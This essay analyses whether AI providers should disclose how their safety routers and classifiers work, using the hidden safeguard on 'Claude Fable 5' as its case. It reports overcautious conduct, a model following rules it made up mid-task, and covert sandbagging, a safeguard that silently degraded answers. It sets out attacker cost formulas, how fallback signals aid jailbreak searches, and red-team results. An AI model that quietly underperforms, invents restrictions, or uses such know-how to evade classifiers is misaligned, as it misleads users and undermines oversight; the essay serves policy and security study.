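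Anthropic did not explain why a hidden safeguard can be narrower, but the likely reason is that attackers who know what triggers a safeguard will adjust their requests to fall just outside it. The provider then has to flag a wide range of similar requests, including many harmless ones. If attackers don't know what triggers the safeguard, the provider can limit it more closely to the requests it wants to stop. A developer asking for ordinary help with AI software would then be less likely to trigger it by mistake.

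Hiding the safeguard therefore has a real benefit for honest users, which critics tended to overlook. However, the honest users whom the safeguard still catches can't tell that it has caught them. Anthropic called its choice the wrong tradeoff because it decided that making the safeguard harder to probe didn't justify what it had done to users. It did not withdraw the claim that people can probe visible safeguards.

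Anthropic's choices at the launch also limit the argument. Its cybersecurity and biology safeguards were visible from the first day, although a mistake there could be far more dangerous than helping a rival laboratory with training software. Anthropic evidently thought it could make those safeguards strong enough to withstand probing, and accepted more false positives as a result. The June statement is better evidence that secrecy is convenient than that it is necessary, because hiding the fourth safeguard saved development time.

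### What an attack might cost

A rough formula shows how disclosure could change an attacker's costs. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds and c the price of an attempt. The attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, and nearly all of them fail. Suppose each failure produces a flag, the provider closes an account after k flags, and the account is worth A dollars. Each flag then costs the attacker about A/k, and the expected cost of one success is about:

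(1/p) × (c + A/k)

The table applies this to five invented cases. In each one, an attempt costs a cent and an account is worth $20.

| Case | Chance per attempt | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details secret, account closed after 20 flags | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 × ($0.01 + $1) | $10,100 |
| Details published, account closed after 20 flags | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 × ($0.01 + $1) | $1,010 |
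| Details published, account closed after 2 flags | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 × ($0.01 + $10) | $10,010 |
| Classifier weights published, attacker tests privately | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 × $0.01 | $100 |
| Details secret, no visible reaction, $5 to judge each answer | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 × ($0.01 + $5 + $1) | $60,100 |

In the first case, lost accounts make up $10,000 of the $10,100. The price of a request hardly matters, so a provider that wants to make attacks expensive should focus on closing accounts quickly and making new ones hard to open. In the third case, closing accounts ten times sooner would almost cancel out a tenfold gain from disclosure. But honest users would also lose accounts, such as a hired security tester whom the classifier misjudged twice.

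Publishing the classifier's weights is much worse for the provider than publishing a description. Even if the weights don't help the attacker guess better, they let the attacker test privately without being flagged, which cuts the attacker's cost by 99%. The real saving would be a little smaller, since the attacker still has to check that the main model gives a useful answer. The last case estimates how much hiding the router's reaction adds to the attacker's cost. That estimate depends heavily on the $5 figure, and an attacker who got another AI model to judge the answers cheaply would avoid most of the added cost.

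The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attackers learn from their failures. It also gives only the average cost. With a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt, about one attacker in ten succeeds within roughly 1,050 attempts, which cost about $1,060. It also ignores sharing and stolen accounts. If 1,000 people share a jailbreak that cost $10,100 to find, the cost is about $10 each. Someone using stolen accounts would pay much less to find one.

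The effect of disclosure also depends on how much a success is worth to the attacker. A ransomware gang might pay $10,100, while a bored teenager wouldn't pay $1,010. Disclosure changes the outcome only for attackers who would pay between $1,010 and $10,100, and nobody knows how many there are. The formula also leaves out any benefit to the provider from outsiders who read the details and report a weakness.

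The biggest gap is that the tenfold increase in p is an assumption. Tenfold is probably far too high if a provider reveals only that a router exists, or lists topics that any attacker could guess. An exact threshold is also less useful than it sounds to an attacker who can't see the scores. Researchers would need to measure whether any realistic disclosure short of the weights makes attacks ten times easier.

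### Kerckhoffs's principle

A well-known objection to relying on secrecy is Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Programmers often shorten this to "no security through obscurity". A critic of secret routers would add that if a classifier fails once people understand it, the provider should build a better one.

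The principle works very well for encryption. Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief privacy adviser, uses the example of RSA, a standard method of encrypting internet messages, in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001). Anyone can read how RSA works, and experts have attacked it for decades, which is a good reason to trust it. Only each user's private key is secret. If a thief steals Bob's key, Bob can make a new one, and Alice's messages remain safe because she has a different key. Swire points out that an attacker has to start from scratch with every user.

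A classifier has no equivalent of a cryptographic key, which is secret, hard to guess, and easy to replace. The provider can easily change the threshold, but this only trades missed attacks for false positives. An attacker doesn't need the classifier's secret weights, which are impossible to guess, because one wording that passes is enough. Once an attacker finds that wording, the provider has to retrain the classifier, and a new version trained on similar examples will probably share some of the old weaknesses.

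Guessing is also far more likely to succeed against a classifier than against encryption. A 128-bit encryption key has about 340 trillion trillion trillion possible values, and a wrong guess gives no hint of the right one, so even an attacker who knows how the encryption works can't guess the key. An attempt to get past a classifier may have a 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 chance of success, and a near miss can suggest what to try next, so knowing how the classifier works can help an attacker in practice.

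Swire allows for an exception of this kind. He notes that in some periods the best codebreakers could read anything the best codemakers sent. If mathematicians found a way to break RSA, hiding the encryption method would become more useful again, because no fundamentally strong method would be available. Anthropic's concession about universal jailbreaks suggests that classifiers are in roughly this position today.

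I think this reply is a good answer to the demand to publish everything, but it doesn't refute Kerckhoffs's principle, which is about what a designer may rely on. A provider can design a classifier to withstand informed attackers and still keep its threshold private as extra protection. Anthropic's hidden safeguard is harder to defend because, by the company's own account, hiding it meant not having to spend the time needed to make it robust.

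Providers could also try to create something more like a key by changing their defences often. Swire suggests that designers vary software at random, so that what an attacker learns from one copy or on one day is less useful on the next. A router could do this by switching between several classifiers. But a chemistry student who asks the same question on Monday and Tuesday might then get an answer from the best model the first time and a weaker one the second, with no way to work out why.

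### When secrecy helps

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) tries to explain how soldiers can be right to hide their defences and cryptographers right to publish theirs. Swire sorts disclosures into four cases by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders, and names each case after the setting where it is typical. He was writing about computers and armies long before AI routers existed, so the routing examples in this table are an application of his model.

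| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: the fact that a service restricts help with bioweapons | Open source: a general design that outside researchers can criticise |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: exact thresholds and weights | Information sharing: a working jailbreak that also affects other providers |

Other companies need information about a working jailbreak to protect their own models, but publishing it would also give it to people who want to use the jailbreak. The natural solution is to share it only with those who can fix the affected models.

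Swire attributes the difference between armies and computers to repetition. In his 2001 draft, a pit covered with leaves may well catch the first intruder, but the next one will walk around it. In a computer network, the first intruder can tell thousands of others where the pit is. Secrecy therefore loses its value when attackers can easily try again, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. He gives firewalls, mass-market software and encryption as examples.

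An AI service seems to fit that description only partly. Requests are cheap and jailbreaks spread easily, but the attacker doesn't own the system. This point came up in a debate on a security mailing list. According to Aitel (2004), in *Re: Security & Obscurity*, Swire answered the objection that people can attack a program as often as they like by pointing out that this isn't always true of software running on someone else's computer. An AI provider can close accounts, limit the number of requests and watch for suspicious patterns. These controls make the service harder to attack repeatedly than a program on the attacker's own laptop, although there are still many ways in.

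It is hard to know how much attackers learn from each attempt, as Shostack, a security specialist, argued in his criticism of the model in *Swire on Disclosure* (2004). He warned that defenders who underestimate this learning make bad decisions because they expect a secret to last for weeks when it won't. He also argued that attackers need only enough information to get started. In a comment on the post, Swire agreed that the learning is often hard to estimate, and accepted that there would be less reason to keep secrets if Shostack was right about the second point. An AI company that keeps its routing private has the same problem, and may expect the details to stay secret for months when attackers will work them out in an afternoon.

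Swire makes an exception for surveillance. An intruder may learn nothing about a hidden camera even after many visits, whereas he would discover a pit by falling into it. Swire cites the Second World War, when the Allies were reading German messages but sometimes did not act on them, because moving a convoy every time they learned of an attack might have revealed to the Germans that their code was broken.

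A visible fallback is like the pit in this comparison, and Anthropic's hidden safeguard was an attempt at something more like the camera. Unlike a camera, though, silent degradation affects innocent people, because it gives developers who have done nothing wrong worse answers. Account monitoring is much closer to the camera. For Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that stretch over many requests. If it published exactly what makes an account look suspicious, attackers could space out their requests to avoid detection, and honest users would gain little. I think the case for secrecy is strongest here, because monitoring can work without attackers noticing and without changing anyone's answers.

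Another part of the model supports keeping the classifiers themselves secret. Disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them and no central authority can make sure they install a repair. Anyone who runs a copy of a popular program needs to hear about its flaws, but only Anthropic can repair Claude's router. In that respect the company is more like an army than like the makers of open-source software. Outside experts can still help, but Anthropic can show them details privately and pay them to look for weaknesses, as it did with Fable 5.

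Secrecy can also deprive a defender of the chance to discourage attacks. Swire gives the example of a high castle wall, which attackers can see from far away before deciding whether to attack. Anthropic seems to see some value in disclosure. In the system card, it explained that Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguard works in two stages, and that it had weighted the training data towards longer tasks because these make widespread abuse possible. Anthropic evidently doesn't think that publishing every architectural detail is dangerous.

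### Commercial reasons for secrecy

Companies also keep secrets to make money. Swire (2006), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats security and competition as largely independent motives. A company may have a weak security reason and a strong commercial reason to withhold the same detail. If it mentions only security, customers can't easily tell that its stronger reason is commercial.

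Protecting trade secrets is the most ordinary commercial motive for withholding routing details. A good classifier requires carefully chosen examples, months of testing and clever engineering to make it inexpensive to run, and a competitor would like to have all of this for free. The security statements above don't mention this motive, so we can only infer that it influences what AI companies publish about routing, but it would be surprising if it didn't. It can justify withholding training methods and weights, but it is a poor reason to withhold a notice that a different model has answered, because a competitor can't build anything with that notice.

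A provider may also want to hide routing that saves money, since secret switches to a cheaper model would let it avoid awkward questions about what a subscription buys. It might argue that users would exploit published rules to get the expensive model more often, but OpenAI published rules of this kind for GPT-5. Keeping such rules secret doesn't make anyone safer, and if users can raise the company's costs by knowing them, the company should address that through usage limits and prices.

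The most serious accusation is that companies use safety to hold back competitors. Anthropic faced it over Fable 5's restriction on frontier AI development. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording, in which Anthropic said the safeguard would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". The terms in question ban building competing models. Critics saw the policy as self-interested. Dean Ball told his followers that it strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour, Goldman reported.

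Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, was more sympathetic in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from using Fable 5 to develop frontier models, even if the motive was partly or mainly competitive, but he called the hidden design a serious mistake. This seems right to me. A company doesn't have to help its rivals, but it can refuse them openly, and a competitive motive doesn't justify taking a customer's money and secretly providing worse work.

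Sometimes a provider's commercial and safety motives can't be separated. Anthropic's distillation safeguard protects the company's investment, but Anthropic also fears that other developers would release copies of Fable 5 without adequate safeguards. Publishing the exact signs of distillation that the classifier checks for would help copiers, so there is a fair argument for withholding them even if Anthropic cares mostly about its revenue. But Swire warned in 2001 that companies with monopoly power tend to hide more than is good for society. Competition between AI providers should limit this, but only if customers know enough about the routing to compare services.

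## The case for publishing routing details

Misuse is rare, so even a good classifier can flag more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Honest people therefore bear much of the burden of a safety router. The users' argument for disclosure is that they can hardly complain about a router if they don't know what it did. Researchers have a separate argument, which is that they need to know which model they are testing. A third argument is accountability, since a company can use a hidden safeguard to protect its business as well as the public.

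### Users who can't correct a mistake

Suppose a man whose wife has just died talks to ChatGPT every evening and pays for a subscription because he likes one model. One night he writes that he doesn't know how to go on without her, and the router sends the message to a more cautious model, which replies stiffly and recommends a crisis line. Unless he knows that a different model answered, he may think he said something wrong. Knowing would let him explain that he is grieving but safe, or at least not take the change of tone personally.

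He may also feel that he isn't getting what he paid for. One subscriber whom Nield quoted wrote that "adults deserve to choose the model that fits their workflow, context, and risk tolerance". Publishing the rules wouldn't give subscribers that choice within ChatGPT, but to choose sensibly between services, customers need to know before they pay which subjects will go to another model.

A comment on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a June 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a developer who asked Claude Fable 5 for help building a debugging tool. The service called the request a cybersecurity violation and switched to Opus 4.8, which didn't recognise the kind of tool the developer meant. Because the switch was visible, the developer opened a new chat and explained what had happened. Fable 5 then helped build the tool and found many bugs in a project of 200,000 lines.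 Nobody outside Anthropic can say why the second attempt passed, but without a notice the developer might have concluded that Fable 5 was bad at debugging.

Users can't count on noticing a weaker answer themselves. Another commenter on the essay was checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper when the service switched to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's work was so good that the commenter would not have known about the switch without the notice.

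One could reply that a substitution nobody notices does no harm. That may be true of a recipe or a birthday poem, but it is wrong when the user asks a model to look for mistakes, because a weak search and a clean result look the same. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a program contains a serious bug. The stronger model would miss such a bug 10% of the time and the weaker model 40% of the time, and neither reports bugs that aren't there. If the stronger model finds nothing, the chance that the program still has the bug is:

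(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

If the weaker model finds nothing, the risk is about 29% (the numbers are invented). A developer who thinks the stronger model checked the program will underestimate this risk by a factor of three, and may release the program without asking anyone else to review it.

Providers benefit from notices too. The LessWrong essay argues that Anthropic's classifiers had become more precise partly because users could see false positives and complain about them. A hidden safeguard would still make mistakes, but users wouldn't know to report them. It could also expand to new subjects without outsiders noticing, since users who got worse answers couldn't tell whether the safeguard or a general decline in the model was responsible.

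The users' argument supports publishing topics and error rates, and notifying users of routing events. A chemistry teacher would need the error rates to judge whether a subscription is worth the money. None of these people needs the exact threshold. Learning that his message had scored 0.71 against a threshold of 0.65 would not help the grieving man decide what to do next.

### Researchers who don't know what they measured

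A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. When a router sends some of the tasks to a second model, the overall score is a mixture:

score = (1 − f) × a + f × b

Here f is the share of tasks that go to the second model, a is the first model's score on the tasks it keeps, and b is the second model's score on the rest. If a is 80% and b is 60%, the combined score is 78% when f is 10%, and 74% when f is 30%. A provider that lowered its threshold between two tests could therefore make its model look four points worse without changing either model. (These numbers are also invented, and they ignore the fact that a different threshold would change which tasks each model gets.)

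*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that evaluators ran into this problem as soon as Fable 5 came out. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, found that about 8% of the tasks in its main index fell back to Opus 4.8, and it counted those answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI, which also tests models, published two sets of scores, one that included the fallback answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure.

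| Test by Vals AI | Score with Opus 4.8's answers | Score with refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 93.18% (2nd place) | 55.56% (94th place) |

The overall index hardly moved, but the gap on the science questions is almost 38 percentage points. A reader who looked only at the index would have missed the problem. If both scores come from the same run, Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers that put Fable 5 in second place.

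Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, shows that the second model can also lower a score. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, but the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. The switch probably explains much of the drop. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 24.0% of all the tasks, which roughly suggests that the diverted tasks were no harder for GPT-5.5.

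The evaluators could do these calculations because the fallback left a record, but they had to search for it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, put it in a separate log rather than in the answer. With silent degradation, they would have had only the combined score and could not have worked out which answers the safeguard had weakened. Understanding AI reported that critics of the hidden safeguard worried about this and about its effect on AI research in the public interest.

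For some safety research the problem is worse than an unclear score. Researchers study whether a model might sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability while appearing to try. A hidden safeguard like Anthropic's makes a model do roughly that, as the LessWrong essay points out. If a team had caught Fable 5 sandbagging on a question about training AI models, it could not have told whether the model had developed this tendency by itself or Anthropic had added it. The essay also reports that almost none of a group of the author's friends in safety research could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, so they were very reluctant to use Fable 5.

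Reproducing a result later is harder still, because providers keep adjusting their safeguards. The DeepLearning.AI article calls any score that includes the classifiers a moving target. To deal with this, researchers need a machine-readable notice on each affected answer and a version label that changes whenever the provider changes the router. They don't need the threshold. If a June test used version 12 and an August test used version 15, readers know not to treat them as the same experiment. An attacker learns from the label only that the router has changed.

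Notices let a researcher remove Opus 4.8's answers from a study, but they don't show how Fable 5 would have answered the questions it never received. Vals AI reported that nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions led to refusals, so the public version of Fable 5 could barely be measured on the subjects where its abilities matter most for safety. Publishing the classifier's threshold wouldn't help, because evaluators would need access to the model without its classifiers, which a provider can't safely give to everyone.

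### Safety or competition

A company might want to limit help with frontier model development because it worries about dangerous AI or because it worries about its market share. Anthropic's hidden safeguard would have affected the same users in either case, so outsiders couldn't infer the motive from who was affected.

Will Brown of Prime Intellect, a startup that works on open-source AI, said it felt as if Anthropic were telling the public "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research", according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. *Open platforms beat power plays*, a commentary by a former member of the Google Brain research team, compares the restriction to Google forbidding people to use its search engine for work on a competing one. That is a fair objection, but it would be just as fair if Google announced the ban on its home page, because disclosure lets people see what a company restricts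 without settling whether it should.

Disclosure would also have helped customers check a claim Anthropic made about the safeguard's effects. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the system card, in which Anthropic said it expected the safeguard to have "minimal behavioral impact" apart from limiting frontier development. This factual claim suited Anthropic, and no customer could test it. With a visible fallback, customers can test it at least partly by comparing the work that triggers the fallback with the topic Anthropic announced.

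A dispute in November 2026 shows how long the suspicion can last. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reported complaints about a range of uses, including AI research. According to Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, the startup founder Pietro Schirano claimed that Claude tried to sabotage AI research at every stage, and he built a tool called DoNotSabotage to keep his work away from Claude. Jake Kozloski, who runs a matchmaking company, accused Claude of deliberately damaging a system that estimated people's IQ and of quietly ignoring users' preferences about skin colour.

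Edwin Arbus, a spokesman for Anthropic, denied that the company trained Claude to sabotage anything. He said the company no longer weakened answers about AI research while the model was running, though it had done so for two days after Fable 5's launch. Anthropic had limited the AI research abilities of a later model, Fable 5.2, but he said the limits made it less capable and did not make it secretly spoil people's work. He blamed the reported behaviour on excessive caution, in which Claude keeps following rules it made up during a long task. Anthropic saw the same behaviour in Opus 5.5, which did not have those limits, and in its internal work.

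Arbus's explanation is plausible, and the evidence against it is weak. Drew Breunig, the founder of another startup, pointed out that asking a chatbot about its own behaviour proves nothing, because it will nearly always apologise. But he also thought that Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the forefront of AI. People don't usually suspect sabotage when software makes mistakes, but Anthropic had announced in June that it would secretly give some customers worse answers, so customers had a reason to wonder whether a mistake was deliberate.

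Event notices can reduce this suspicion only if the provider also promises that they are complete, so that a user who sees no notice in ChatGPT or Claude can conclude that no safeguard weakened the answer. A company that sends notices for cybersecurity but reserves the right to act silently on other subjects does little to reassure its users. A promise about the router also wouldn't have covered Fable 5.2, whose limits came from training. Users could learn about those limits only from the model's documentation.

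The accountability argument therefore supports publishing a full list of topics, a notice for every intervention and error rates for each group of users. An overall rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. For example, a classifier for frontier AI development might flag 2 in 1,000 harmless programming requests overall, but 200 in 1,000 from small AI companies. A competition authority would have reason to investigate the second figure.

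### What the critics of Fable 5 objected to

The best-known critics of the hidden safeguard are easy to enlist on the side of full publication, but their actual objections were narrower.

On launch day, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model which "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me" is "categorically misaligned". A misaligned model pursues aims that differ from those of the people it is supposed to serve. Lambert found the visible cybersecurity and biology filters quite sensitive and possibly frustrating, but thought Anthropic had the right to use them and was consistent in doing so. He asked why Anthropic had not built the same kind of classifier for AI research, and saw this as a sign that it was protecting its market position. After Anthropic made the hidden safeguard visible, he added that the change addressed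 a key concern but had not fully repaired trust.

Lambert also wanted AI companies and public researchers to share information about safeguards, and thought Anthropic should explain more about how competitors copy its models. That goes further than a notice and might well include some details of the architecture, but it isn't a request to publish thresholds or weights.

The Decoder reported that Dean Ball called the covert approach "shockingly hostile". A company could answer that objection by disclosing the limit. Disclosure would do less to address his worry that the policy made AI safety look like an excuse for monopoly.

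Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, had a different complaint, which disclosure would not resolve. In a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced, he proposed that anyone who wants to slow AI self-improvement should stop the leading laboratory from using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Anthropic had done the reverse, which he said would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power. He added that he didn't want a slowdown himself and would prefer to open the technology up.

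Simon Willison was "not at all keen on a model that silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals, and he thought the justification sounded rather like science fiction.

In these statements, Lambert and Ball object to covert limits, Howard objects to unequal access, and Willison objects to both. None of the four asks for the numbers inside the classifier.

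### The comparison with shadowbanning

Social media companies have faced similar complaints about shadowbanning, in which a platform hides or demotes someone's posts without telling them, so they may never learn why so few people reply. A commenter on the LessWrong essay compared Fable 5's hidden safeguard to shadowbanning. The commenter argued that both practices fail against determined opponents, who will study the system and adapt, but deceive ordinary people, who lack the time and expertise to find out.

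Another reader doubted the first half of this, because a competitor who has never seen Fable 5's best work on AI research may struggle to recognise a weakened version. That doubt is reasonable, but if a rival laboratory has trouble noticing the safeguard, so will honest users, such as a student whose harmless request triggered it.

The comparison with shadowbanning is useful mainly because it explains why users are suspicious. A post may have few readers because the platform demoted it or because it was dull, and people whose posts do badly have an incentive to believe the first explanation. AI users who get a poor answer are in the same position, but their suspicion is harder to check. A friend can confirm whether a post is visible but can't look up the answer that Claude would otherwise have given. The consequences also differ, because a hidden post loses its audience, while a weakened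 answer may end up in a developer's working product.

Platforms have a decent reason to demote some posts secretly. If a platform tells a spammer that it has hidden his advertisements, he will open another account. Anthropic uses the same reasoning to defend hidden safeguards, but the argument gets weaker as the share of innocent people among those affected rises. Because the argument depends on that share, providers have another reason to publish error rates.

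### Who needs the architecture or the thresholds?

Publishing a rule gives people a reason to change their behaviour, and whether this is bad depends on what the rule measures. If a lender announces that it counts late payments, some customers will start to pay on time, as the lender wants. But if it announces that it rejects applications containing a certain word, applicants will leave out the word. Critics of secret algorithms and defenders of secrecy can both be right, because they may have different kinds of rule in mind.

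A classifier that scores text is like the lender who looks for a word, because rewording a request takes almost no effort. A rule requiring security professionals to verify their identity before they get fuller help is more like the rule about late payments. Providers can publish the verification rule in detail, since the easiest way for most people to satisfy it is to be a security professional.

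In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) draw on the experience of computer security to argue that AI companies should disclose more, but they accept part of this objection. They write that disclosing the metrics an AI system optimises can make those metrics easier to game, and that ordinary computer security has no good equivalent of a system that becomes less useful when people know exactly how it works.

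Advocates' best evidence for outside scrutiny is the history of anonymised data. Around 2000, many organisations believed they could safely publish a database once they had removed the names. Researchers then identified people in data that companies including AOL and Netflix had released. These demonstrations persuaded organisations to take the risk seriously after theoretical warnings had failed to. An AI company may be similarly overconfident about its classifiers, and outsiders may find weaknesses that its own staff missed.

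However, those researchers succeeded because they had the data, and a general description of the method would have been much less useful. The equivalent for a router is permission to test it thoroughly, or a copy of the classifier. Hall and colleagues describe a widely shared view in computer security that people who find a flaw should disclose it in stages, usually beginning with those who can fix it. They don't say that everyone should get such access at once. This is a good argument for giving researchers access to the router's architecture, but a weaker one for publishing all of it.

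Some architectural details are useful to everyone, though. Users should know that a router reads attached files and earlier messages, because they can then remove a log file or start a new conversation. They should also know whether past flags can affect their account, so that a business, for example, can give each customer a separate identifier. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish such facts, which suggests they see little danger in it. A description of what the safeguard is and isn't meant to prevent would also help. Hall and colleagues argue that such statements let people judge where a system is safe to use.

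People who want to know how often a router is wrong need its error rate, because the exact threshold reveals little about this. At a threshold of 0.62, one classifier might flag 1 in 1,000 harmless requests and another 1 in 20. A provider could also retrain its classifier and double the number of mistakes without changing the threshold.

Someone who distrusts the provider might still want the threshold and weights, but only because the company could publish false or flattering error rates. Running the classifier on an independent set of requests would settle whether the rates are accurate. One trustworthy body can do that for everyone, whereas publishing the weights would let every attacker test requests in private. Hall and colleagues make a similar point about public trust, noting that most people who type a card number into a website don't understand encryption and rely on experts and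 institutions that have examined it.

### Notices for people in distress

One problem with the users' argument is that a notice may hurt the people a provider most wants to protect. A message saying that the service has detected signs of a mental health crisis could make a frightened person feel watched or judged, and could embarrass them if someone else saw the screen. They might stop talking. Even the developer whose debugging question triggered the cybersecurity safeguard found the experience "very jarring" and rather offensive, and was surprised to react that way. This anecdote is weak evidence about people in crisis, but it suggests that a notice can feel like an accusation.

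A notice could also help someone avoid the safeguard. If a person who is thinking about suicide learns that certain messages are routed to a more careful model, they may stop mentioning the subject to keep the model they prefer.

These are good reasons to be careful about the wording, but silence has drawbacks for the same people. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night will probably notice when it sounds different. A plain label naming the model would show them that the software had changed, without offering a diagnosis. The reason for the switch could stay behind a link for anyone who wants to read or dispute it. A developer should get a more informative notice, and the difference seems justified because a developer needs to repair their work, while a distressed person first needs a helpful reply.

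Under OpenAI's original arrangement, people had to ask ChatGPT which model was active. A small permanent label would also improve on that, though it might still unsettle some users. OpenAI could ask the mental health experts it has worked with to help test different labels before deciding that vulnerable users are better off not knowing.

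## Does secrecy slow attackers?

The security case for withholding details depends on whether people who know more about a safeguard break it sooner. There is some direct evidence that attackers break a classifier sooner when they have its weights. There is much less evidence that it helps them to know a safeguard's general design or to be notified when an attempt has failed.

### What an attacker might know

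Anthropic has already published the two-stage design of the safeguard meant to stop people from getting Claude Fable 5's help with ransomware. It modelled the safeguard on its constitutional classifiers. According to the system card, the first stage is a probe that reads the main model's internal activity, and the second is a separate language model. The service combines their results to decide whether to block the conversation.

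The attacker doesn't have the weights of the probe and the second model, or the thresholds. But the attacker can tell from a visible fallback that an attempt has failed, and that signal alone is enough to search for a wording that passes, although the search may take a great many attempts.

An attacker can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. For example, in September 2025, ChatGPT users could see from the telemetry which messages the router had rerouted, but they knew almost nothing about how it decided.

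Attackers can also find substitutes for what providers keep secret, such as a similar classifier to practise on. Secrecy slows them only to the extent that the substitute is worse than the real system, so the value of secrecy is hard to estimate without testing.

### The tests of Fable 5

Before the launch, Anthropic wrote a set of realistic hacking tasks, such as exploiting a software flaw, developing ransomware or breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that a model at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest the safeguard had worked rather than that the model lacked the skill. Most testers worked on these tasks. Some attacked Fable 5, while others attacked the older Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards.

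| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body | Fable 5's final launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single answers, then several steps of some attacks; no reliable way to complete a long attack |
| Public bug bounty, run with the security company Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
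| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of short tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one attack to the launch version, and about five more on another technique | One exploit of a flaw in Firefox, and several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5's classifiers or a close variant | About 20 hours on ransomware | No jailbreak |
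| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but no completed task |
| An unnamed partner | Fable 5's final launch safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No help with harmful single requests |

No tester found a universal jailbreak, which is impressive. The best-known figure comes from the launch post, where Anthropic said that its bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak "in over 1,000 hours of testing". However, those hours come from the public competition, whose participants were attacking Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. The two models had the same second-stage classifier but different probes, because Anthropic has to train each probe on the model it reads.

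Fable 5 itself faced only the 2,000 private submissions. Their failure is fairly weak evidence of extra strength. In the public competition, about one attempt in 50,000 led to a successful jailbreak. At that rate, 2,000 submissions would produce 0.04 successes on average, so a result of zero is what we'd expect even if Fable 5 were no harder to break than the public target. (This treats a submission as equivalent to an attempt, which may not be quite right.)

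Participants in the competition also lacked some advantages that real attackers have. They couldn't reach the model through the API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker, a version of Opus 4.7 that doesn't refuse harmful requests, could rewind and try again. It completed 73% of the short tasks against Opus 4.7's usual safeguards and 57% against those of Opus 4.8, but only 5% against Fable 5's. Some of these tasks were very simple, and Anthropic doesn't regard the 5% as a significant weakness.

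The unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks and none worked, while AISI's experts built their own and within hours had one that worked for single answers. Providers can train their classifiers on public attacks, so an attack becomes much less useful once it is public. AISI's success presumably owed more to skill and persistence than to public information, although Anthropic doesn't say what the institute had been told. AISI also warned that its team had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test, so the hours it spent are a poor measure of how Fable 5 compares with other models.

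An attacker who learns from the published design that Anthropic weighted its training data towards long tasks might infer that short requests are less well defended. But AISI needed only a few hours to get single answers, so the hint could hardly have saved such a skilled team more time than that. It could save a less skilled attacker more, but that person would still have to complete a long attack, which is much harder.

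Notices may also reveal less during a long task than during a short one. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, which tests hacking ability rather than jailbreaking, and the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts after an average of 27 turns. An attacker who sees a flag after that many turns knows the attempt has failed but not which turn caused the flag. 10a Labs similarly found that the classifiers reacted both to risky keywords and to the overall pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared together.

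These tests give a rough idea of how hard the safeguards were to break in mid-2026, but they don't measure how secrecy affected that difficulty. Anthropic gave several outside testers examples of what it wanted to block, so they knew more about their targets than an ordinary attacker would. It doesn't report giving one team the design and withholding it from a comparable team.

### The suspension of June 2026

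On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government issued an export control order, effective immediately, requiring Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including those on its own staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, but the company had received only verbal evidence. It had also seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Anthropic complied, but said the order was probably a misunderstanding and complained that the government hadn't followed a transparent process grounded in technical facts.

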